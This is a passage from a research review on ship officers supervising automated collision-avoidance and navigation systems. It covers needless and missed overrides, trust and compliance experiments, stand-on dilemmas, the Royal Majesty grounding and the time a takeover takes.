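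Ferry crews apply a similar test to their automation. Aalberg's *Increased autonomy of maritime transport* draws on nine days of fieldwork on three highly automated Norwegian car-ferry routes, including interviews with 31 seafarers. The seafarers judged the system by their own professional standards, which Aalberg sums up as the question "Does it do the same as we would?", and their trust grew gradually as they watched it perform.

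### Too early or too late

Of the 40 plans that resembled AIM's first choice, 23 matched it only moderately, usually because the navigator intended to act later and make a bigger change. Much of this difference arose because the researchers had set AIM to give advice once a ship was within 24 minutes of its closest approach, so that suggestions would appear at the start of each run. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of real manoeuvres in Norwegian waters, where ships manoeuvred on average 18 to 20 minutes before closest approach, with wide variation. AIM's advice therefore came a few minutes early for a typical navigator and much too early for some.

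An officer can change the setting, but no single value suits every area and density of traffic. The navigators also wanted to wait and see whether the encounter would develop as they expected, so their apparent objection to AIM's timing was partly doubt about the other ships.

In the Storfjorden experiment, the complaint was instead that the system started its manoeuvre too late, and this did lead to overrides by officers who didn't want to wait. Timing may be the easiest cause of overrides to remove, because the system could let the officer start a plan early or postpone it.

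### Rules, and customs that bend them

*Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that people reject advice because it breaks a rule. It reports two experiments with imperfect decision aids in a simplified computer game. In the first, the aid accounted only for safety and recommended turning in whichever direction would leave the most distance between the ships. In the second, it also accounted for efficiency and whether the turn followed the rules of the road.

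In both experiments, participants relied on the aid heavily but not completely, and their trust ratings did not match how much they relied on it. They favoured advice that agreed with the rules, even when it was somewhat less safe. This preference was especially strong in the second experiment, where the rules were part of the algorithm. Wickens and colleagues conclude that a yes-or-no rule affects compliance more than a continuous quantity such as distance.

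*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) gives figures from this earlier work. The student participants faced a ship approaching from starboard, so the rules favoured turning right to pass behind it.

| | Share |
|---|---|
| Recommendations that were correct | 87% |
| Recommendations that participants followed | 71% |
| "Turn right" recommendations followed | 89% |
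| "Turn left" recommendations followed, against the rule | 63% |

Pharmer and colleagues describe the earlier aid as weighing safety and efficiency but not the rules. This description doesn't exactly match either version, so the percentages can't safely be attributed to either experiment.

The figures still give a minimum for needless overrides if they all cover the same encounters. Out of every 100 recommendations, 13 were wrong and participants rejected 29. Even if they had spotted all 13 errors, the other 16 rejections, or 55 per cent of all rejections, would have been needless. The true share was probably higher, because few people would have spotted every error. When an aid is correct 87 per cent of the time, someone who can't tell good advice from bad does best by following all of it, even though following 71 per cent may look roughly right. With only two directions to choose from,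 rejecting 29 recommendations in 100 at random would reduce the number of correct turns from 87 to about 66.

The ships also passed more than twice as far apart when participants followed the aid as when they didn't. Some of this difference may have arisen because people rejected advice more often in difficult encounters, where the ships would have passed closer anyway. Predictability matters at sea as well as distance. A give-way vessel that passes behind the other ship does what that ship's officer expects, and a predictable turn may be safer even if it leaves less room. Some of the rejections that reduced the passing distance in the game might therefore have been reasonable on a real bridge.

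To reduce the bias against rule-breaking advice, the same group added the rules to the algorithm and offered incentives in *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance with an Imperfect Decision Aid* (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021). Participants complied more often, even when the advice broke the procedure they had learned, but still less often than the aid's reliability warranted. In the first experiment of the 2025 paper, 72 psychology students each played 40 encounters with an aid that gave equal weight to distance, efficiency and the rules. The researchers told them about all three factors, and compliance was again higher than in the earlier work.

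This suggests that people object less to a breach when they know the software has taken the rule into account. However, the researchers compared separate experiments, and the participants got a new algorithm and new instructions together, so either might explain the increase. The students had also just learned the rules and had eight seconds to choose a turn. Officers who have worked under the COLREGs for years may feel more strongly about them, or know better when to depart from them.

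An apparent breach of the rules may also be a misunderstanding. In two of the AIM encounters, AIM displayed a manoeuvre even though Charlie was the stand-on vessel, which confused some navigators. In one of these encounters, AIM's plan was to hold course and speed for at least 15 minutes and turn only if the other ships had done nothing by then, which is compatible with Rule 17. Some participants also mistook a 360-degree turn for ordinary advice because AIM didn't label it as an emergency manoeuvre.

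A careful officer who follows local custom may disagree with software that follows the rules. Captains told Aalberg that in certain waters ferries usually give way to large cruise ships, even when the ferry is the stand-on vessel. The cruise ship's crew expects this, so a ferry that held its course could be in danger. *The Use of Automatic Identification System Data* (2020), a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, finds similar habits in recorded ship tracks from Puget Sound, where ferries pass oncoming vessels starboard to starboard and cross the traffic lanes at angles other than 90 degrees.

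The people who follow these customs decide for themselves how to avoid other ships. A captain who waits for cruise ships would presumably override a planner that held the ferry's course, but the automation on Aalberg's ferries could not plan avoiding manoeuvres, so the conflict never arose. There is therefore good evidence of local customs that would lead to overrides, but not of the overrides themselves.

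### What the system cannot see or do

Ferries in regular service provide the best record of takeovers. For *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022) observed work on one automated Norwegian car ferry and, in summer 2021, interviewed three of its navigators and two from a similar ship. They call the ferries *Korsvika* and *Vikhammer* to protect the crews' identities. Both could follow a set route by themselves, and the *Korsvika* could also dock itself.

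The automatic crossing system could not avoid collisions, so to give way the navigator pressed "MANUAL", slowed down to let the other vessel cross ahead, and then pressed "AUTO CROSS" to resume the crossing. Small pleasure boats caused the most trouble, because the people on board often didn't know the rules or misjudged the ferry's speed. One navigator, whom Veitch and colleagues call Robin, also took control in windy weather. The automation would have let the ferry roll, so Robin steered a little north and then a little south across the waves to keep passengers from falling.

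In these takeovers, the navigators knew what the system could not do and stepped in when needed, as someone with calibrated trust would. Attributing the takeovers to distrust is therefore misleading. In the wind, the system worked as designed, but the design did not account for the passengers' comfort.

The amount of manual steering is not a measure of distrust. The *Korsvika*'s crew used automatic mode for 50 to 70 per cent of crossings, and the *Vikhammer*'s crew used it for nearly all of theirs. But some of the *Korsvika*'s manual crossings were practice, which its owner had written into the operating procedures to maintain navigators' skills. On the *Vikhammer*, one navigator had not steered a crossing by hand for a year and a half.

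With newer systems, a takeover can be a rejection of the system's plan. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* describes a Norwegian ferry whose system requires the navigator's approval for any change of route in automatic mode. A navigator who rejects the change and steers around a sailing boat by hand overrides a plan that may have been good. On the ferries of 2021, a navigator who steered around the boat was making a manoeuvre that the system could not make. The older interviews therefore show what navigators watch for, but not how often they would reject a modern planner's proposals.

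There is weaker evidence that doubt about the sensors themselves causes overrides. In a survey comment collected by Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik, one officer wrote that today's systems have too many unreliable sensors to work without supervision, but this was about automation in general rather than a particular manoeuvre. The AIM trials were a poor test of such doubts because all three ships in the simulator broadcast their positions by radio. AIM received no radar data and depended on these broadcasts, so a navigator at sea would have had good reason to worry about boats that don't transmit their positions.

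### Who answers for the decision

One AIM participant said that officers must not be afraid to say the system is wrong, and must "make sure it is your own decision". Others called AIM a "black box" that they would hesitate to trust. Wärtsilä had not disclosed its algorithms in detail, so an officer who followed a bad suggestion would have had trouble explaining why it had seemed good.

Navigators on the automated ferries remained responsible for the ship and its passengers while the software did more of the steering. Robin described the crew as "the backup if something happens". Some of the seafarers Aalberg met worried about their professional reputation, since passengers might wonder what the captain was doing on the bridge. They welcomed automation as a tool they could use or put aside, but were much less happy about the idea of a ship that made its own decisions.

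This evidence shows how officers feel about responsibility, but not that any officer took control because of it. Responsibility can also lead an officer to leave the system alone. On the ferries Aalberg studied, an alarm sounded near the dock to signal that the navigator should take over, as the safety procedures required. If nobody did, the ferry stopped and held its position. In fog, some crews deliberately ignored the alarm, let the ferry stop by itself, and used the time to look around before docking. They used their authority to rely on the system more than their instructions allowed. Aalberg leaves open whether this was a clever adaptation or a drift into unsafe habits.

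### From scepticism to overrides

Seafarers' low trust in increased autonomy may not lead to many overrides of the automation they already use. Aalberg reports answers from nearly 7,000 seafarers on Norwegian ships in 2023. Their average trust in increased autonomy was only 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 2,016 bridge officers gave an average of 4.08 when asked about the automation they already had on board.

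Trust in existing automation meant agreeing with statements such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems", while trust in increased autonomy meant agreeing that self-driving vessels would make seafaring safer. An officer can therefore doubt the industry's move toward autonomy and still approve a turn that an existing system proposes.

Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (September 2026), draws the same distinction. Bridge officers generally trust their present systems and treat them as an extended set of tools. Those most committed to their profession are especially mistrustful of future autonomous ships. In the survey, each extra point of professional commitment went with 21 per cent less trust in autonomy, after allowing for age, experience, ship type and other factors. Aalberg argues that some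 of this mistrust may come from an unspoken worry that seamanship will matter less. He also warns, in *Seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships*, that opinions may rest on rumours and vague impressions because there are so few autonomous ships to judge by.

The reasons seafarers give are also broader than objections to a manoeuvre. Aalberg and Kongsvik (2026) used a statistical method that finds recurring topics in text to analyse comments from 1,009 captains and mates. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* lists the 12 topics they found. Five concern whether the automation will work and whether people can step in:

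- the overall need for reliability and human control
- the reliability of the automation itself
- the ability of people to override it
- backup systems
- the ability to cope with different conditions, such as high waves

The other seven concern the wider running of the ship:

- important tasks such as maintenance and evacuation
- a continued human presence
- seafarers' competence and alertness
- emergencies
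- the size of the crew
- usable systems and proper training
- a gradual, controlled introduction

Doubts about a system's reliability or its performance in rough seas could well lead an officer to override it. But wondering who will evacuate the passengers gives an officer no reason to reject a turn to starboard. One respondent was worried about alertness, complaining that crews were becoming lazy because they expected an alarm for everything. Such crews would be more likely to miss a needed override than to override the system unnecessarily.

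Evidence from ferry crews is another reason for caution about assuming that general scepticism leads directly to overrides. In the survey, seafarers on domestic ferries were among those with the least trust in increased autonomy. Yet on the automated ferries he visited, Aalberg found that crews had high trust in automatic crossing and docking, and sometimes relied on them too much. However, the survey and the fieldwork didn't necessarily involve the same people, and crews who work with automation every day may have come to like it.

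Pharmer and colleagues also found relatively low correlations between trust and compliance in both of their 2025 laboratory experiments. They cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found no significant tendency for people who trusted automation more to depend on it more. Changing the automation's reliability affected both trust and dependence, but the effect on trust was more than twice as large.

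Distrust caused by the system's own performance can still lead people to reject its advice. In the second of the 2025 experiments, the aid was less reliable in difficult encounters. Participants trusted it less in those encounters and followed its advice less often, although the researchers had expected them to rely on it more when the problem was hard. This distrust concerned a particular aid and arose during use, so it resembles the AIM navigators' reaction to a bad early suggestion more than a seafarer's opinion of autonomous ships.

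A favourable attitude is an equally poor guide to what people will do. Nobody in the AIM trials began with a negative view of decision support, and most said afterwards that they would like the system on board. Yet Weber and colleagues found no sign that it had influenced the navigator's actions in 16 of the 29 runs they classified.

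## Overrides caused by doubt about another vessel

A navigator can trust the sensors, the software and its handling of the COLREGs, and still take control because the plan depends on another ship cooperating. This problem is worst on a stand-on vessel, where the system's plan is to hold course and speed while the other ship keeps clear.

### The stand-on dilemma

A ship under supervised autonomy is heading east at 10.5 knots. Another power-driven ship, 4 nautical miles away and 49 degrees off the port bow, is heading south at 12 knots. They will collide if neither changes course or speed. The southbound ship must give way because the eastbound ship is on its starboard side, so the eastbound ship's system correctly proposes keeping course and speed.

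Since the courses are at right angles, the ships approach each other at

√(10.5² + 12²) = 15.9 knots

The 4 miles therefore give the officer about 15 minutes, and hesitating for two minutes uses up about half a mile. The southbound ship is already late compared with the Norwegian average of 18 to 20 minutes.

Rule 17 lets the officer act once the southbound ship is clearly not doing what it should. But if a stand-on ship manoeuvres before its crew can reasonably assume that the other ship is failing to act, it is likely to bear part of the blame for any collision, according to a standard guide to the rules by Cockcroft and Lameijer, cited in *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023).

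The officer is required to act only once the southbound ship can no longer prevent a collision by itself, which may be very late. With the ships one mile apart and less than four minutes left, an instant 90-degree turn to starboard by the southbound ship would still leave about 0.75 miles between them. Real ships take time to turn, so the duty to act begins earlier if the southbound ship is a loaded tanker than if it is a nimble ferry. Even so, the officer may have several minutes in which action is allowed but not required.

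Whether to override in those minutes depends on the system as well as the other ship. Let q be the probability that the southbound ship fails to give way in time, and r the probability that the system, if left alone, then fails to avoid it. The probability that the plan is unsafe is

p = q × r

Suppose the officer puts q at 20 per cent and the threshold for intervening is again 5 per cent. If the system is very good at last-minute avoidance and r is 5 per cent, p is 1 per cent and the officer should leave the system alone. If r is 50 per cent, p is 10 per cent and the officer should take over. An officer can therefore think that the system is right to stand on now and still override it because it may react too late if the other ship does nothing.

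In 2023, Weber and colleagues ran simulations with two programs: AIM, a Wärtsilä decision aid that they set to carry out its own suggestions, and SHIPMAN, developed by Seamade. SHIPMAN keeps a stand-on ship on its course and speed, so an officer supervising it would have to make any avoiding manoeuvre that Rule 17 required.

### When two manoeuvres cancel out

Suppose the officer waits until the ships are 2 miles apart, with seven and a half minutes left, and then takes over. At the same moment, the southbound ship turns 30 degrees to starboard. The table gives the closest point of approach with and without this late turn, assuming every change takes effect immediately.

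| Eastbound ship's action at 2 miles | Southbound ship carries on | Southbound ship turns 30° to starboard |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps course and speed | Collision | 0.6 miles |
| Halves its speed | 0.6 miles | 0.2 miles |
| Turns 30° to port | 0.5 miles | 0.1 miles |
| Turns 30° to starboard | 0.4 miles | 1.0 mile |

If the eastbound ship slows down or turns to port, the southbound ship can pass ahead of it. But the southbound ship's late turn is meant to take it behind the eastbound ship, so the two manoeuvres conflict. After a turn to port, which Rule 17 discourages, only about 180 metres separate the ships. A turn to starboard fits well with the late turn but leaves the least room if the southbound ship never reacts. The best override therefore depends on a guess about whether the southbound crew will turn.

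An earlier override leaves more room between the ships. A 30-degree turn to starboard at 4 miles would leave 0.85 miles if the southbound ship carried on, or 0.73 miles after two minutes' hesitation. But at 4 miles the southbound ship still has plenty of time to give way, so an early override is also more likely to coincide with its manoeuvre.

In the *COLREG 2* simulations, a container ship at 20 knots had to give way to a tanker at 14.5 knots. Both ships were automated and running AIM, but the researchers had given the tanker a much larger safety domain, the area around a ship that the software tries to keep clear. The container ship turned to starboard late, on a track that would enter the tanker's domain. The tanker, which should have stood on, then made a marked turn to starboard, and the container ship swung back to port in response. A human override on the tanker could have had the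 same effect.

### The ferry that gave way

Five of the seven officers needlessly overrode the system in the fifth Storfjorden scenario, in which a ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship despite being the stand-on vessel. Anyone who relied on Rule 15 to predict the ferry's movements would have been wrong.

An officer who knew that ferries in some Norwegian waters wait for large cruise ships might have expected this. Better software would have removed the doubt only if it also accounted for that custom.

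The ferry may not have caused the five overrides. Some officers may have taken over before it did anything unusual, either because they wanted to start the manoeuvre sooner or because they didn't understand the plan's purpose.

Unlike the officers, the experts could also replay the encounter and see what the ferry did. If the replay showed no danger, they would mark an override as wrong even if the officer had reasonable doubt about the ferry. Some of the five overrides may therefore have been sensible caution.

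This defence is weaker for the two officers whose own manoeuvres led to close-quarters situations, because doubt about a ship is a reason to keep well away from it.

### Meeting a strange ship

Several experiments have tested how people steering a ship themselves respond to unpredictable vessels. In *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, a master's thesis at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, Baldvinsson (2025) put seven experienced navigators in a realistic simulator, where they met a vessel whose behaviour departed from established norms. Baldvinsson recorded their manoeuvres and eye movements, had them rate their workload, and interviewed them afterwards.

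All seven navigators thought that the other vessel was breaking the rules. They had little trust in the vessel and found it harder to keep track of the situation. The simulator data showed that they adapted their manoeuvres from one scenario to another. One navigator used the radio, and Baldvinsson suggests that the outcome of such a call may affect how predictable the other ship seems.

Navigators who reported more effort spent less time actively manoeuvring, with a correlation of −0.54 (p = 0.045). People who are struggling may hesitate, or watching and waiting may itself be hard work. A correlation of that size needs about 14 data points to give that p-value, so the calculation probably counts two runs by each navigator as if they came from different people. If so, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

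An older experiment also links rule-breaking by another ship to mental workload. In *Cognitive Demands of Collision Avoidance in Simulated Ship Control*, Hockey, Healey and colleagues (2003) had operators steer set courses on a computer-based radar simulator in 100 six-minute trials. In the emergency trials, another ship created the danger by breaking the rules, and the demands on the operator rose markedly as the trial went on. Hockey and colleagues relate this result to uncertainty about other people's intentions. A supervisor deciding whether to override in such an encounter would probably also have less attention to spare.

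People may also doubt a ship before it has done anything unusual, because it has no crew. Conceição, Sousa and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels*, presented six encounters to 73 naval cadets and 37 professional mariners. In each encounter, the other ship was randomly assigned to be crewed, uncrewed or of unknown type. Participants read the relevant rule just before each encounter, then reported when they would act and how they would change course and speed. Another 33 people dealt with similar encounters in a simulator game, which recorded their manoeuvres.

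In the simulator, participants tended to pass closer to crewed ships than to uncrewed or unidentified ones. They also took longer before passing uncrewed or unidentified ships. Conceição and colleagues suggest that participants were giving themselves more time and distance to assess something unfamiliar, but most of the differences they found were not statistically significant.

Participants' stated confidence in autonomous ships averaged 3.2 out of 5, and the researchers found no evidence that it affected their decisions. A navigator who expresses confidence in autonomous ships may therefore still want more room around one. If an automated planner leaves the same distance around every vessel, that navigator might override its plan for passing an uncrewed ship but accept the same plan for a crewed one. This is plausible but untested, because participants had no automated plan to accept or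 reject.

### Why intentions are hard to predict

Competent navigators differ widely in when they think a ship should give way. In *Declarative ship arenas under favourable conditions*, Zarzycki, Gil and colleagues (2025) surveyed 64 navigators, including captains and pilots. The navigators looked at radar pictures from a large passenger and vehicle ferry, with another ship approaching from each of 12 directions. They chose the distance at which they would manoeuvre or, if the other ship had to give way, would expect it to turn.

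For a ship on the port bow in open sea, the average answer was about 3.4 miles. One standard deviation on either side, calculated on a logarithmic scale, gives a range of about 2.1 to 5.7 miles. In the worked example, an officer who expects the other ship to turn at 5.7 miles would have to wait nearly 14 minutes if its navigator prefers to turn at 2.1. The officer could easily conclude that the navigator was ignoring the rules, when he or she was only used to turning later.

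Even experienced navigators disagree about when to expect a manoeuvre. Zarzycki and colleagues report that in open water junior officers expected one at about 1.5 to 2 times the distance that captains and pilots did. The pilots agreed least among themselves, although there were only eight of them. The survey assumed good weather, plenty of time and a single dangerous ship, so navigators may disagree more in harder conditions.

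Automated ships add to the variation in timing, because theirs depends on settings that a nearby officer can't see. In the simulations, Weber and colleagues set AIM to act 12 or 18 minutes before closest approach, while SHIPMAN gave way in a crossing at 30 ship lengths. The next table applies these settings and the survey answers to the southbound ship in the example.

| How the southbound ship decides when to turn | Distance | Time left |
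|---|---|---|
| Cautious navigator (one deviation above average) | 5.7 miles | 21 minutes |
| AIM set to 18 minutes | 4.8 miles | 18 minutes |
| Average navigator | 3.4 miles | 13 minutes |
| AIM set to 12 minutes | 3.2 miles | 12 minutes |
| SHIPMAN on a 169-metre ship | 2.7 miles | 10 minutes |
| Late-acting navigator (one deviation below average) | 2.1 miles | 8 minutes |

At 4 miles, two of these six would already have turned and the other four would still be on course. So if the southbound ship hasn't turned by then, the officer on the eastbound ship can't tell whether it is going to give way.

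A decision aid's settings can also change what a ship does. When the researchers tried AIM with four time settings in the same encounter, it suggested different kinds of manoeuvre. In the overtaking runs, the ship being overtaken never kept its course and speed, although the rules require it to. In a crossing, a stand-on ship whose planned route bent to port turned to port, although AIM had labelled that manoeuvre contrary to the COLREGs. AIM was still under development, and Wärtsilä did not intend it to run without a person's approval, so these errors don't show how a finished product would behave.

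The researchers also compared automated ships with human crews in the same three-ship encounters. The human crews' tracks looked orderly, while the automated ships' tracks were erratic under some settings. The researchers compared the tracks by eye, in calm conditions with few ships. The survey shows that people disagree about distances, but perhaps crews can differ about when to turn and still adjust to each other as an encounter develops, whereas the programs applied fixed settings.

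People who know the rules don't always coordinate well. *Why do ships 'zig' when they should have 'zagged'?* (Window, 2023) describes 26 simulator runs in which two qualified mariners shared command of a ship but could not speak or signal to each other. They had the same instructions and data about an approaching ship, and they treated their own vessel as stand-on. In 22 runs, one officer countermanded or cancelled the other's action. Many made a series of small turns to port or starboard, and only one pair passed a mile clear.

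All the participants had perfect scores on test questions about the rules for stand-on and give-way vessels. One said that in those waters it was "easier to slide to port to give everyone room". The ban on communication was artificial and probably caused some of the conflict. Visibility was only 3 miles, so the officers should have been following the rule for restricted visibility, under which neither ship stands on. Window's runs still show that two officers on the same bridge may disagree about what their own ship should do next, and an officer on another ship has even less information.

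### Sharing planned routes

One possible remedy is for ships to send each other their planned routes. Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, tested this with 24 experienced navigators, half in Gothenburg and half in Southampton. The researchers ran six scenarios, each with and without shared routes. In each scenario, three navigators worked on separate simulated bridges for about half an hour.

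The electronic chart showed the next seven waypoints, or planned turning points, of each nearby ship. It could also calculate where two ships would meet if both kept to their routes and present speeds. In the worked example, the display might show that the southbound ship planned to turn west in five minutes, which would give the officer a good reason not to override.

| | Without shared routes | With shared routes |
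|---|---|---|
| Average distance when a ship acted | 3.6 miles | 4.1 miles |
| Average resulting closest point of approach | 0.9 miles | 1.1 miles |
| COLREGs breaches, meeting and overtaking | 0 | 3 |
| COLREGs breaches, crossing | 2 | 8 |

With shared routes, the navigators acted a little earlier and passed slightly farther apart, but they broke the COLREGs eleven times, compared with twice without them. None of the breaches led to a collision. Most occurred in crossings, where it was already fairly simple to work out the correct action from the rules. In one crossing scenario, set in the Dover Strait, the display could suggest that the ships would stay clear of each other if they all followed their routes, but acting on that forecast might mean breaking the rules.

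Aylward and colleagues had too little data to test the averages properly. By a rough calculation, a split of the 13 breaches at least this uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time if shared routes made no difference and each breach was equally likely to occur with or without them. The true figure is probably higher, because one confused encounter can produce several breaches, so they were not independent. The researchers also counted a breach even if the ships had agreed on the manoeuvre by radio, and they did not analyse the radio calls, so some of the breaches may have been sensible arrangements.

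The more serious danger is that officers will mistake another ship's displayed route for what its crew intends to do. If the southbound ship slows down for a fishing boat, its displayed route stays the same until somebody on board updates it. Aylward and colleagues consider such an update hardly conceivable in typical traffic. The information is then wrong when the officer on the eastbound ship most needs it.

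Of the 24 participants, 14 thought the risk of overreliance was high or extremely high, but 17 still considered the shared route information trustworthy most of the time or always. Seventeen also thought it likely that navigators would shift from radar and looking out of the window to the chart display when judging the risk of collision. Shared routes might therefore reduce needless overrides but cause officers to miss necessary ones while they wait for a planned turn that the other vessel never makes. The trial could not measure either effect, because the navigators were steering their ships themselves.

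Other proposals try to predict what ships will do or have the ships agree on it. *Enhancing collision avoidance in mixed waterborne transport* identifies four patterns of navigational preference in recorded tracks from the port of Rotterdam, in order to predict ships' paths better and give autonomous ships routes that crews on conventional ships are less likely to misread. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A negotiation method for cooperative collision avoidance between ships*, propose that ships in mixed traffic negotiate, since existing methods have each ship work out its own manoeuvre. The officer on the eastbound ship would learn more from an agreement than from a planned route, but would still have to watch whether the southbound ship kept to the agreement.

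## Missed overrides and takeovers that go wrong

A missed override usually starts well before the ship is in danger. A system that seldom fails gives its supervisor little reason to check it, so a failure can go unnoticed for hours. When a sign of trouble appears, the supervisor finds an innocent explanation for it, because the system has nearly always been right. By the time the supervisor accepts that the system has failed, there may be too little time left to take control and turn the ship.

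Checking less can seem reasonable. Suppose a position receiver fails silently once in 1,000 four-hour watches, and an officer compares it with a second instrument every half hour. The officer will make about 8,000 comparisons for each failure they catch. An officer who stood two watches a day and stopped checking could expect to spend about 500 days at sea before missing a failure.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

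On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

The autopilot followed a programmed track and used satellite positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from heading and speed alone. It chirped for one second and showed the abbreviations SOL and DR on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot's software did not check the part of the signal that marked the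 data as invalid, so it steered by the estimates as if they were satellite positions.

Wind and sea then pushed the ship west-southwest. It grounded about 33 hours later (not 24, as Lee and See write), 17 miles off its track, so the error had grown by only about half a mile an hour.

To guard against bad positions, the autopilot calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both calculations relied on the same heading and speed data, so the two wrong positions agreed almost exactly and the alarm did not sound.

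On earlier voyages this alarm had usually sounded when the GPS signal failed, so the officers had come to rely on its silence as a sign that the signal was good, instead of reading the receiver's status. The NTSB calls this a primary/backup inversion, a term from the aviation researchers Wiener and Curry.

Their manual checks had the same flaw as the alarm. The master required officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the plots showed the ship on its track. Comparing these positions with those from a second receiver, which used radio signals from land stations, would have revealed the error. The chief officer testified that he compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's expected position by then, about 14 miles off its track, and the NTSB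 concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking.

The ship also had a depth alarm, which the officers normally set to sound when the water under the keel was less than 3 metres deep. On this voyage they had left it at zero, the setting for harbours. At 3 metres, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

### Cues explained away

As the ship neared land, the officers received several signs that it was in the wrong place.

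| Approximate time | Cue | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | An object appeared on radar where the officers expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer assumed that it was the buoy. It was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes |
| 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, to port | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The red lights were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the lanes |
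| 21:45 | The next buoy had not appeared | The second officer told the master that he had seen it |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship swerved to port and then to starboard | The second officer switched to manual steering |

The second officer later said he had reported seeing the buoy, although he had not, because the GPS showed the ship on track and "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". After the swerve, the master ran to the bridge, set the second radar to a range of 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The second officer had been using a range of 6 miles, too short to show the island. The master ordered the rudder hard to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond.

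An officer who considers such cues one at a time may dismiss them all. Suppose the officer starts with a 1 in 1,000 suspicion that the ship is far off track. A missing buoy is 20 times as likely if the ship is off track as if it is not, and strange red lights are 100 times as likely. Alone, the missing buoy raises the probability to 2 per cent and the lights raise it to 9 per cent. Together they raise it to 67 per cent, if the two cues are independent. These invented numbers illustrate how much evidence an officer loses by explaining away the first cue before the second arrives. Even a 2 per cent suspicion would have justified checking the other receiver, which took seconds.

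The NTSB thought the electronic map was so convincing that the officers were "sailing the map display". Their trust rested on three and a half years of good performance, and they probably didn't know that the alarm could fail in this way. The NTSB therefore blamed the owner's training and the equipment's design as well as the officers' overreliance.

### Faults in the simulator

Seafarers also had difficulty recognising and diagnosing automation faults in two more recent simulator studies, with 50 and 60 participants, reported in *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (Chan, 2024). The first study included a rudder fault and a drifting gyrocompass, which can take a ship off course gradually, as the loose cable did. An officer who notices a problem but blames the wrong instrument may leave the faulty one in control.

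People can also notice a warning and still trust the system. In one study, more than half of the participants showed signs of trusting the autopilot even though they had acknowledged that the ship's position was changing and the off-track alarm was sounding. It is unclear whether they were standing a simulated watch or answering questions about one, and people may be more patient with an alarm when answering questions about it than when hearing it on a bridge. Continued trust also does not always mean a missed override, because an officer can leave the autopilot on for a minute while checking the position by other means.

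Inattention doesn't explain every miss. In the Storfjorden experiment, officers missed needed overrides even though an alert had called them to examine each plan.

### How long a takeover takes

To take over, a navigator must notice the problem, understand it, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out, and then the ship must respond. The takeover succeeds only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(choose) + t(act) + t(ship) < time available

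A delay in any of these steps leaves less time for the rest. Zhang and colleagues found in their review that unsafe human control actions cluster in handovers and emergencies, when all five steps have to happen quickly.

Researchers have little direct data on takeovers from automated ships. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues therefore surveyed 47 master mariners about a similar experience, being called to the bridge by a junior officer. Until the call, the ship runs without the master, much as an automated ship runs without its supervisor. The masters estimated how long they had needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and how much time had been available to deal with it.

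| Average, in minutes | Most recent emergency call | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 10.3 | 8.1 |
| Time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Time left to choose, act and wait for the ship | 7.1 | 5.0 |

In the most stressful cases, the masters had about 21 per cent less time overall and 30 per cent less time left once they had understood the problem. The averages also include some slow responses. Nine of the 47 said they would need five minutes in an emergency, in which time a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 miles. The longest answer was 10 minutes, which is more than the average time available in a stressful call.

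Even when ships don't collide, a three-minute delay can make them pass much closer together. In the earlier example of the eastbound stand-on ship, suppose an alert reaches the officer when the ships are 2 miles apart, and the southbound ship carries on. If the officer immediately turned 30 degrees to starboard, the ships would pass 0.4 miles apart. If the officer first spent three minutes working out what was happening, the ships would be 1.2 miles apart, and the same turn would leave about 0.25 miles between them. The time the ship takes to turn would reduce that distance further.

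The survey may overstate the delay for an operator who already sits at a console, since masters often have to come from another part of the ship. Wróbel and colleagues cite estimates of around 20 seconds or more for someone already in the control room. But the masters had a colleague to tell them what was wrong, while someone who takes over from software may have only alarms and messages. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, and only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages. The survey also relies on memory, and masters may remember a frightening few minutes as shorter or longer than they were.

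### Twenty seconds or sixty

Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) timed takeovers directly in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*. The data evidently come from the experiment behind *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, in which 32 participants supervised simulated passenger ferries on a canal in Trondheim, Norway.

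The ferry was 8.4 metres long and travelled at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry correctly slowed to a stop to let the boat pass. This put the ferry in the path of a second boat, and the software could not handle two boats at once. The participant had either 20 or 60 seconds to take control before a collision. Some participants received a warning, while others had to notice the danger themselves. They supervised either one ferry in light traffic or three in heavy traffic.

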